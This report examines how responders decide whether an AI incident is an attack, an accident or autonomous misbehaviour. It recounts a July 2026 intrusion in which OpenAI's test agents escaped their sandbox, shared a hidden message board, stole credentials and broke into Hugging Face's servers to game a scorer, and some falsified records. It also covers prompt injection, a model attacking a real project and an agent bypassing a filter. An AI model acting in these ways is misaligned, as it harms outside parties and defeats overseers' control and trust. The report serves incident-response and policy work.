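# Deciding whether an AI incident is an attack, an accident or autonomous misbehaviour

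## Three possible origins and why they point to different authorities

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people, property, rights or the running of critical infrastructure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on this definition. Responders need to know early what started an incident. It may be an attack, in which someone used or hijacked the system to do damage; an accident, in which something broke; or autonomous misbehaviour, in which the system did harm that nobody told it to do. Some incidents mix these. Public bodies have settled roles in attacks and accidents, but none has a clear claim to lead when a system has misbehaved by itself, so the first judgement about origin strongly influences who takes charge.

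In an invented case, a regional water company uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps and file maintenance reports. At 2.40 on a Sunday morning, the agent raises the pressure settings at two pumping stations, and within 15 minutes it copies network diagrams and customer records to a storage address outside the company. The duty engineer has an alarm and a list of commands issued under the agent's own account.

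Three different causes could have produced the same alarm and the same commands. An intruder might have hidden instructions in a supplier's document that the agent read on Saturday, a technique known as prompt injection. An engineer might have pasted the wrong station's limits into a configuration file and pointed the nightly backup at an old address. Or the agent, told to cut the electricity bill, might have found its permitted range too narrow and bypassed it, moving the data to a place where it could work without the company's restrictions.

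*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on training an AI model called ROME, describes how a cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations early one morning: attempts to reach internal networks, and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an accident or an attack, in the form of misconfigured network controls or an outside compromise. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, with no pattern in time. When the team matched the firewall's timestamps against its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The prompts contained no request for mining, or for the connection the agent opened to an outside address, which was of a kind that can let a remote machine in past the firewall.

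The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They largely determine how it responds to an input, and every running copy of the model shares them. A sandbox is a set of restrictions, such as a block on internet access, that limits what a system can affect outside it. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. It is evidence of the model's reasons, but not proof.

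### Attack, accident, autonomous misbehaviour

In an attack, a person, group or state deliberately causes harm by directing an AI system at a target or by compromising someone else's system. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attack on the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown adversary got into the utility's office network and used Anthropic's model Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server that led towards the industrial controls, although the adversary had shown no prior interest in such equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude then ran an automated password-guessing campaign against the server, without success. Although Claude selected the server through its own analysis, the case is an attack because a person directed Claude at the utility and kept it working there.

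Human misuse of an AI system counts as an attack, though published schemes differ on this. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which draws on more than 200 recorded incidents, groups misuse with attacks on AI systems as intentional harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, proposes separating "AI under attack" from "misuse or malfunction", based on whether the AI system is the target or the tool. That split makes sense for the people doing repairs, since a poisoned dataset and a fraudster with an ordinary account need different fixes. Hoffmann's grouping is more useful for choosing which authority leads, because both cases involve an adversary who will adapt to the response.

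An accident is harm from a fault, a misconfiguration or a human error, where no one intended the harm and the system did not persistently pursue a goal against its limits. In December 2025, a service that tracks customers' cloud spending went down in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. The Decoder relayed a newspaper report that an AI tool with permission to act had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The two accounts may be compatible, since an over-broad permission and a bad decision by the tool can both contribute to the same outage. The case looks like an accident on either account, because nobody meant harm and neither account describes the tool bypassing a restriction.

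Autonomous misbehaviour means that an AI system takes significant harmful or forbidden actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined a case at their own organisation, the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unconnected with the test. Without being asked to by the institute, it submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

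Autonomous misbehaviour differs from an accident, such as a misplaced decimal point, mostly in its persistence. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) finds a recurring pattern in the incidents of 2026, in which an agent pursuing a goal finds the permitted route blocked and substitutes its own. One OpenAI model, asked for county earnings data, tried disposable email addresses, searched for leaked access keys and logged in with one. When that produced no data, it supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a website's chart.

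The definition does not mention what the system knew or wanted. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use knowledge to separate misalignment from mistakes. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It makes a mistake when it does not know it is causing harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. That distinction may be better for planning safeguards, but a duty officer has no way to check what a model knew during an incident. Records may at least show what the system did and whether anybody told it to.

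### Which system acted, on whose instructions, and why

"The AI did it" combines three questions that need different evidence: which system acted, who (if anyone) instructed it, and why it acted as it did. For the water company, account logs and network addresses may show within hours that the agent issued the commands, rather than a person using the agent's password. Finding out who instructed it requires the prompts, the operator accounts and every document the agent read beforehand. The answers to these first two questions make up actor attribution. The reason for the behaviour is a separate finding, called the causal explanation.

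If investigators find an adversary's instruction, the incident is at least partly an attack. If they find none, whether it was an accident or autonomous misbehaviour depends largely on why the system acted, which is usually the slowest question to answer.

Finding the cause is slow because logs record actions but not the reasons for them. The ROME team could link the traffic to the agent by matching timestamps, but its explanation that the behaviour emerged as a side effect of training remains an interpretation. A reasoning trace helps, though a model's written reasoning can misstate what drove its actions. An incident may also have several causes. Ezell and colleagues treat it as the end of a chain that runs from training and design, through the tools and information the agent had, to errors in how it understood the task. If malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent, both the text and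 the lack of a filter to catch it are causes. To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and details of its tools, but public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as the reasoning trace.

Lemieux and Abouzeid sorted 18 incidents into 16 entries and gave each a rough rating for confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and another for confidence in the stated reason. Confidence in the actor was high for 13 entries, but confidence in the reason was high for only one, an academic pricing experiment under controlled conditions. The sample makes attribution look easier than it is because it leaves out human-directed misuse and could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, often a developer reporting on its own model. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a responder could identify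 the actor in a new incident. They are better evidence that the reason can remain unsettled long after the actor is known. For example, investigators still dispute the motive of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The explanation of an incident can also change while its attribution stays the same. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026 that Claude models had reached real systems during hacking exercises, after a misconfiguration left internet access open. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. Its September assessment found that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. The incidents were still attributed to the same models, but under the definitions above, the case had moved some way from accident towards autonomous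 misbehaviour.

### What a lead agency does

A lead agency is the public body with the authority to direct and coordinate the response. Emergency planners prefer to name it in advance. The Irish framework reproduced by the HSE, Ireland's health service, assigns road accidents to the police and biological incidents to the health services. The lead agency brings in other bodies and decides who does what. In an AI incident, it would also control the evidence (logs, reasoning traces, copies of the model), speak to the public, and decide whether to shut the system down, as far as its powers over a private operator allow.

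In some older fields, an incident's origin already affects which authority leads the response. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* assigns most malicious chemical releases to the Home Office, the interior ministry, and serious industrial accidents to the Health and Safety Executive, a workplace regulator. If satellite services fail, the technology department leads alone unless the cause is a malicious attack, in which case the Ministry of Defence joins it. But the Food Standards Agency leads on contaminated food in England whether or not the contamination was deliberate. Planners can choose whether origin changes the lead, depending on which expertise and powers they think matter most.

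The argument for having different authorities lead on different kinds of AI incident is that their aims differ. Defence, intelligence and police bodies exist to defeat an adversary, so they want to identify the attacker and cut off access, and they have reasons for secrecy. They may even want a compromised system to keep running for a while to see who comes back to it. A civilian regulator dealing with an accident wants the service restored safely and the fault found, and usually wants other operators to hear about the fault soon.

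If the incident is autonomous misbehaviour, the aim is to contain the system and study it. If the cause lies in the model's weights, which all its copies share, copies at other companies or in other countries may do the same thing, and repairing one water company's installation does little to fix the problem. A hasty restart may also erase the working memory needed to explain the behaviour. The inquiry needs people who can run and examine the model. Many of them work for its developer, which is indispensable to the inquiry but has an obvious interest in its outcome.

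Official practice has only begun to treat autonomous misbehaviour as a category of its own. Raunak and Cihon list reward hacking, in which a system earns its score in a way its designers did not want, under malfunction, alongside hallucinations. They have no separate heading for a system that pursues a goal against its limits. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that by October 2026 NIST had joined the civilian cyber agency CISA and the National Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for such incidents. Because a standards institute, a cyber-defence agency and an intelligence agency issued them together, the subject seems to concern all three, but it is unclear which would lead.

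### What a wrong first answer costs

Suppose the water company's agent misbehaved on its own and the authorities take it for an attack. They hunt for an intruder who does not exist and restrict access to the logs. The developer, which might have recognised the behaviour and stopped other copies of the agent, hears about it late. If suspicion falls on a foreign government, the mistake can also affect diplomatic relations. A milder version of this happened in the ROME case, where the violations kept recurring while the team treated the alerts as a conventional security problem.

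If engineers mistake an attack for an accident, they might restore the last good configuration and restart the agent. This gives the adversary access again if they still have a password, or if a document they planted is still in the folder the agent reads. Restoring the configuration may also overwrite the traces that would have revealed the attack.

Investigators can also blame the AI model for a problem that lies elsewhere, or overlook the model's own misbehaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which poisoned memory shared between agents was mistaken for a misaligned model, and warns that such errors can misdirect the response. If a company replaced the model but kept the memory, the new model would still be using poisoned data. A company that mistakes misbehaviour for a configuration fault will tighten one permission and restart the same model. In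 one case that Lemieux and Abouzeid list, a security filter blocked an agent's download from an Australian government health agency, and the agent fetched the same public file from the agency's pre-production server.

Wrongly suspecting an intruder is much less harmful than wrongly ruling one out. A few hours spent looking for an intruder who was never there do little damage if someone has already stopped the agent and copied its logs. But restarting a water system while an intruder still has access could endanger the people it supplies.

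## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, day by day

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its production servers. Neither company knew at the time who was responsible. Between June 27 and July 20, staff at the two companies interpreted the agents' activity first as a tolerable side effect of a test, then as a security hole in one server, then as an outside attack, and finally as the behaviour of OpenAI's own models. They responded differently to each interpretation.

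Most of the detail comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately. But METR and Redwood did not review how OpenAI had handled its alerts, so the account of who knew what inside the company relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

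| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI traces an alert to a test and lets the test run | 14 before |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | 6 before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| July 11 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 2 after |
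| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | 8 after |
| July 20 | The companies link their investigations | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 10 after |

### June 27 to July 7: a test, then a faulty server

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, to learn the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and was supposed to work alone, but the agents shared an internal server for installing software packages. In May, agents in training runs had begun to leave notes for one another on such a server, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both activities around that time.

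On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why, but responders may have expected the traffic to look like hacking because ExploitGym asks models to hack. They had correctly identified which system was acting, but they should have given more weight to the fact that nobody had told the agents to work on OpenAI's own network. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using them until July 4.

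Late that day, the volume of the agents' activity knocked the server out. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that together amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They handled this as a security incident. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable route. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, and a rebuilt server went into service. Tests resumed on July 7.

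These were sensible repairs to a server, but they did not address why the agents had broken into it. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had observed it in May, and responders had seen it again on June 27. OpenAI had most of the evidence for a better classification, but it was spread across different parts of the company.

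The repairs also left the models unchanged. An unreleased research prototype drove most of the intrusion, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced that model's habit of improvising channels to other agents. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. By that evening they had a new message board on the server.

### July 10 to 17: an unknown attacker

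On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents used this kind of access to extract data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Some timelines, including the one in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), start on July 9, probably because agents that day took over an application elsewhere that they later used as a base for the intrusion.

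Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. They estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous agent framework", apparently built on a tool for security research. The company did not know which model powered it, but said someone might have jailbroken a hosted model (tricked it into ignoring its safety rules) or run an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law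 enforcement.

The main model was one that outsiders could not use or download, and its developer had reduced its safeguards for a test, so both guesses were wrong. Both also assumed an attacker and differed only about what the attacker had used. Hugging Face was right that the system was autonomous and nearly right about the security tool, but its notice did not raise the possibility that nobody had aimed the system at the company. Its logs could show what the agents did, but the instructions and reasoning traces that would have shown that no human had ordered the intrusion were on OpenAI's computers.

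The press adopted the same interpretation. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, describes the incident as apparently one of the first cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

OpenAI also thought the attacker was someone else. On July 17, four days after its agents lost their access, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

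### July 19 to 21: the two investigations meet

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving accounts on the package server. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they began to stop the runs, at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a cluster of research machines. OpenAI now classified the matter as unexpected model behaviour within its own network and had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

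A request to disable some credentials revealed the connection between the agents and the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents had been keeping files in someone's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account, and asked Hugging Face to disable them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and says the company recognised the connection during this exchange.

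The shared credentials suggested a link but did not prove one, because a second thief could have taken the same ones. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. The three matches made coincidence very unlikely, but an intruder could still have taken over OpenAI's server and attacked from there. Ruling that out required OpenAI's own records, which tied the activity to particular test runs.

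The companies have not said when Hugging Face's investigators first noticed OpenAI's server name. If they noticed it before July 16, a phone call might have connected the two investigations several days earlier.

The source of the intrusion was identified nine days after it began, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face's notice. This depended partly on luck, because the activity that set off the July 19 alert was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the break-in. If the agents hadn't set off that alert, OpenAI might have continued to see itself only as a concerned customer of Hugging Face.

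On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion during an internal test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The working classification then changed from attack to autonomous misbehaviour, because neither OpenAI nor an adversary had told the agents to break in.

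OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a model's activity after a serious alert about its behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the earlier default, the run continued on June 27 because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring.

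### The criminal complaint and the FBI

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement while it still believed it was facing an attacker. Its notice does not name the agencies. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) repeats this order of events.

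The FBI declined to comment to Combs (2026) for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* and to Forlini a few days later. When OpenAI came forward, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. There is still no public information on when the FBI received the report, whether it opened an investigation, or what became of the complaint. It is therefore impossible to say whether the change of classification on July 20 affected the federal response, or whether there was much of a response at all.

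The officials who did act in public focused on OpenAI's conduct. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation on August 24. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Both inquiries came after the emergency. As far as is publicly known, the two companies had run the technical response themselves, with advisers they chose.

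### What METR and Redwood could examine

At the end of July, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the main board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings.

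They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders, but it had limits. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own machines on July 19. Almost every transcript dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond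 what the text marks. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. METR caught the model making careless mistakes in its analysis. It found no case of the model lying but could not rule it out. Agents had also falsified parts of some of the records. METR found only small trials of this and thinks larger deceptions are unlikely, but it might have missed a successful one. The headline counts are probably about right, since they agree with message traffic that the investigators could trace to individual agents. More detailed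 claims about what the agents were thinking are less certain.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that the models had broken in to get solutions to the test, but METR and Redwood disagree. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. According to METR, they went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

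To measure motives, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were hard to separate.

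In its August 26 post, OpenAI still calls the search for solutions "a primary driver", but it also acknowledges that most agents already had the right answer and that reasoning about the scorer kept many of them working on Hugging Face. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face has also softened its account, replacing a firmer statement about answer keys. METR's explanation seems better, because a hunt for answers does not explain why agents that could already produce them carried on for days. The difference matters for designing the next test, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive METR describes.

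The motive does not affect the classification much, since on either account the agents were trying to pass a test by forbidden means. Their instructions matter more. METR reports that these told each agent to use only one specified flaw in one target program. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Once on the board, agents also received assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. About a quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. An investigator may therefore be able to trace a particular agent's instructions to another agent, but not to a human.

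The transcripts also weaken the case for calling the intrusion an accident. METR read a small sample and found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. This evidence counts against Forlini's suggestion in late July that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. A few agents held back from particular steps, and one declined to join at all, but most went ahead. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

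## What existing law assigns to whom, and where autonomous misbehaviour falls

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, which is the route US policy lays down for an attack. If one of its own engineers had caused the damage by mistake, it might have gone to a regulator or to nobody. The actual incident fitted neither route, and no publicly known federal text provides a third. The United Kingdom and the European Union are somewhat better placed, because they often assign incidents by sector or product, whatever the cause.

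### United States: three leads for one incident

The main US text is the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41. It divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three concurrent lines of work. Threat response is the criminal and national-security investigation, which includes collecting evidence, attributing the activity, linking related incidents and disrupting whoever is behind them. Asset response means helping the victim protect its systems and finding other organisations with the same weakness. Intelligence support means analysing the wider threat and identifying what the government does not know about it.

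In a significant incident, each line of the response has its own lead agency. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads threat response. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, now through its cyber agency, CISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the three together, with private companies where they are needed, but each agency keeps its own legal powers and control of its own people, so there is no single federal commander even for a plain attack.

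An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. For lesser incidents, agencies rely on their ordinary powers and a few shared principles, including that the first agency to learn of an incident tells the others. In the earlier water company example, the theft of customer records alone might not be significant, but pressure changes that threatened a city's supply probably would be.

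The directive covers incidents that have no attacker. Its preamble mentions malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity, and it defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or information. An agent that breaks into a server unprompted meets this definition. But the White House gave the FBI the lead because significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". That possibility is enough for the FBI to lead, and the directive has no procedure for transferring the lead once investigators have ruled out a nation-state actor.

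PPD-41 also fits autonomous misbehaviour badly in practice. It places the investigation "at the affected entity's site", which makes sense when the attacker is out of reach. In July, the affected entity was Hugging Face, but the prompts and reasoning traces that settled the matter were at OpenAI. The directive has no special role for a company whose system caused the incident, unless that company is also a victim, as OpenAI was, since its agents had taken over its own server. None of the three lines of work includes finding out why a model behaved as it did or stopping its other copies. Asset response comes closest, because it covers warning others who share a vulnerability. But the directive treats a vulnerability as something a "threat source" could exploit, and a model disposed to break rules can do so without anyone exploiting that disposition.

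The directive appears to still be in force. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing four unnamed people, that the White House planned to re-examine it. No replacement is publicly known. According to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a guide by a US privacy group, such directives survive a change of president unless a later one supersedes them, but the government does not have to publish them. A classified successor is therefore possible, though secrecy would make little sense for a directive meant to tell hundreds of companies whom to call.

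The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which puts the directive into practice, is older than today's AI agents. The Department of Homeland Security published it in 2016, and CISA released a draft update in December 2024. Public comment closed on February 14, 2025, according to CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, and no final version is publicly known. The draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), still works within PPD-41, so finishing it would not by itself give any agency the lead on autonomous misbehaviour. The draft also includes a severity scale, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. Its six levels run from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The levels rank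 consequences regardless of origin, so an incident caused by a misbehaving agent could be rated black.

The regulator of the affected sector handles accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states oversee drinking water, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices. Under PPD-41, the federal agency for a sector joins the coordination group when a significant incident affects that sector, and it helps the government understand the operational damage. These regulators know their sectors' equipment well, but their powers mostly apply to the utility, airline or manufacturer. A water regulator has no obvious power to make an AI developer hand over reasoning traces, or to suspend a bank's use of the same model.

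The government may not hear about the incident promptly. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for operators to report within 72 hours, but the trade publication ExecutiveGov noted that this duty depended on final regulations, which the administration had delayed until May 2026. On September 28, Poireault (2026) reported in *US*, an Infosecurity Magazine feature, that the rules had still not been issued and important details remained uncertain.

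### A cybersecurity incident without a criminal

Federal law also defines a cybersecurity incident, in the statute that governs the security of federal agencies' own information systems. The definition covers an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Neither part mentions an adversary. The water company's agent copying customer records to an outside address would meet the definition, and the OpenAI agents' conduct would meet it several times over.

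The definition does not cover every harmful act by an AI system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) points out that an agent could make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or move physical equipment without causing a cybersecurity incident. If the water company's agent used its ordinary email account to order a contractor to drain a reservoir, the harm could be severe even though no computer's security had failed. The statute also does not specify who should respond at a private company, because Congress wrote it for federal agencies.

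Computer-crime law is a harder test because it depends on a person's state of mind. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Its computer-damage offences require a person to have intended either the damage or the unauthorised access that led to it. Recklessness about the damage can be enough, but only if the access was intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers intentional acts.

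OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack the targets in a test, but on the public evidence, nobody intended them to enter Hugging Face's servers. METR found that many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, but a court cannot convict a model, and no settled rule treats a model's apparent knowledge as its developer's intent. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff had seen enough by June 27 to know what could follow. But they had seen activity on OpenAI's own network, which falls well short of showing that they intended a break-in at another company.

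Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a law firm's commentary published three days after OpenAI came forward, found no evidence of malicious intent and said it was too early to tell whether anyone had broken the Act. It expected legal responsibility to remain with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the systems. That seems right for civil claims, since a company can be negligent without intending harm, but it is less help in deciding whether there is a criminal case.

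Uncertainty over intent could leave the FBI leading the threat response without its strongest means of getting evidence. The FBI can begin work without proof of a crime, and an unexplained intrusion gives it good reason to start. But to search a developer's premises it would normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime. Each finding that no human directed the system makes probable cause harder to show, so the FBI could lose the ability to search just as the inquiry turns from the victim's logs to the developer's records.

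### United Kingdom: the department that already handles the subject

Under Britain's lead government department rule, the department responsible for a subject day to day normally also leads in emergencies involving it, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates central government, settles doubtful cases. If the water company were English, the environment department would lead on the threat to supply, with the Drinking Water Inspectorate as the specialist regulator. The department could arrange bottled water and check the pumps before anyone knew whether an intruder, an engineer or the agent had changed the settings.

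The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, leads the technical response to nationally significant cyber incidents, and the National Crime Agency usually leads the criminal investigation of serious ones. For the most serious category of incident, ministers take strategic charge through COBR, the government's emergency committee, while the Centre coordinates the work below them. The Centre advises and assists victims but does not regulate them.

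The Centre would probably still handle a break-in by an autonomous agent. It defines a cyber incident partly as a breach of security policy "in order to" affect a system, which suggests a purpose, but also as unauthorised access or attempted access, which an agent can gain without anyone's direction. The definition refers to the Computer Misuse Act, so it shares some of that Act's bias towards human offenders. The Centre's staff would be very unlikely to refuse to help a hospital because the intruder was software, but they would be less well placed to decide what should happen to the model afterwards.

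On the ordinary reading of the rule, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would be the natural candidate to lead if the emergency were about a model's behaviour rather than its effects on one sector. The department is responsible for AI policy and contains the AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models. Its claim to lead would be stronger if a model misbehaved in several sectors at once.

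The institute has expertise, but the government created it inside the science department and gave it no statutory power to compel a developer to open its records or withdraw a model. The institute might also be involved in the incident itself. In the Mythos 5 case of July 2026, the institute's own test led the model to attack a real software project. If that had grown into a national emergency, the science department would have led the response to an incident that began in its own organisation. The Cabinet Office could appoint another department to lead, but no other has comparable staff.

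### European Union: two reports to two kinds of authority

EU law treats the security of a service and the safety of an AI product separately. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires operators in important sectors, including drinking water, to report significant incidents to a national cyber response team or another competent authority. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product-safety rules. One failure at a water company could therefore lead to two reports, one from the water company and one from the AI provider.

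NIS2 covers events that compromise data or digital services, regardless of cause. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the operator suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Asking for a suspicion is sensible because the operator can revise it later. But the warning only separates suspected malice from everything else, so when an operator reports no such suspicion, the authority cannot tell without asking whether the cause was a mistyped setting, for example, or an agent that worked around its restrictions. For large-scale incidents, each member state must also designate a cyber crisis authority, and name a coordinator if it has more than one.

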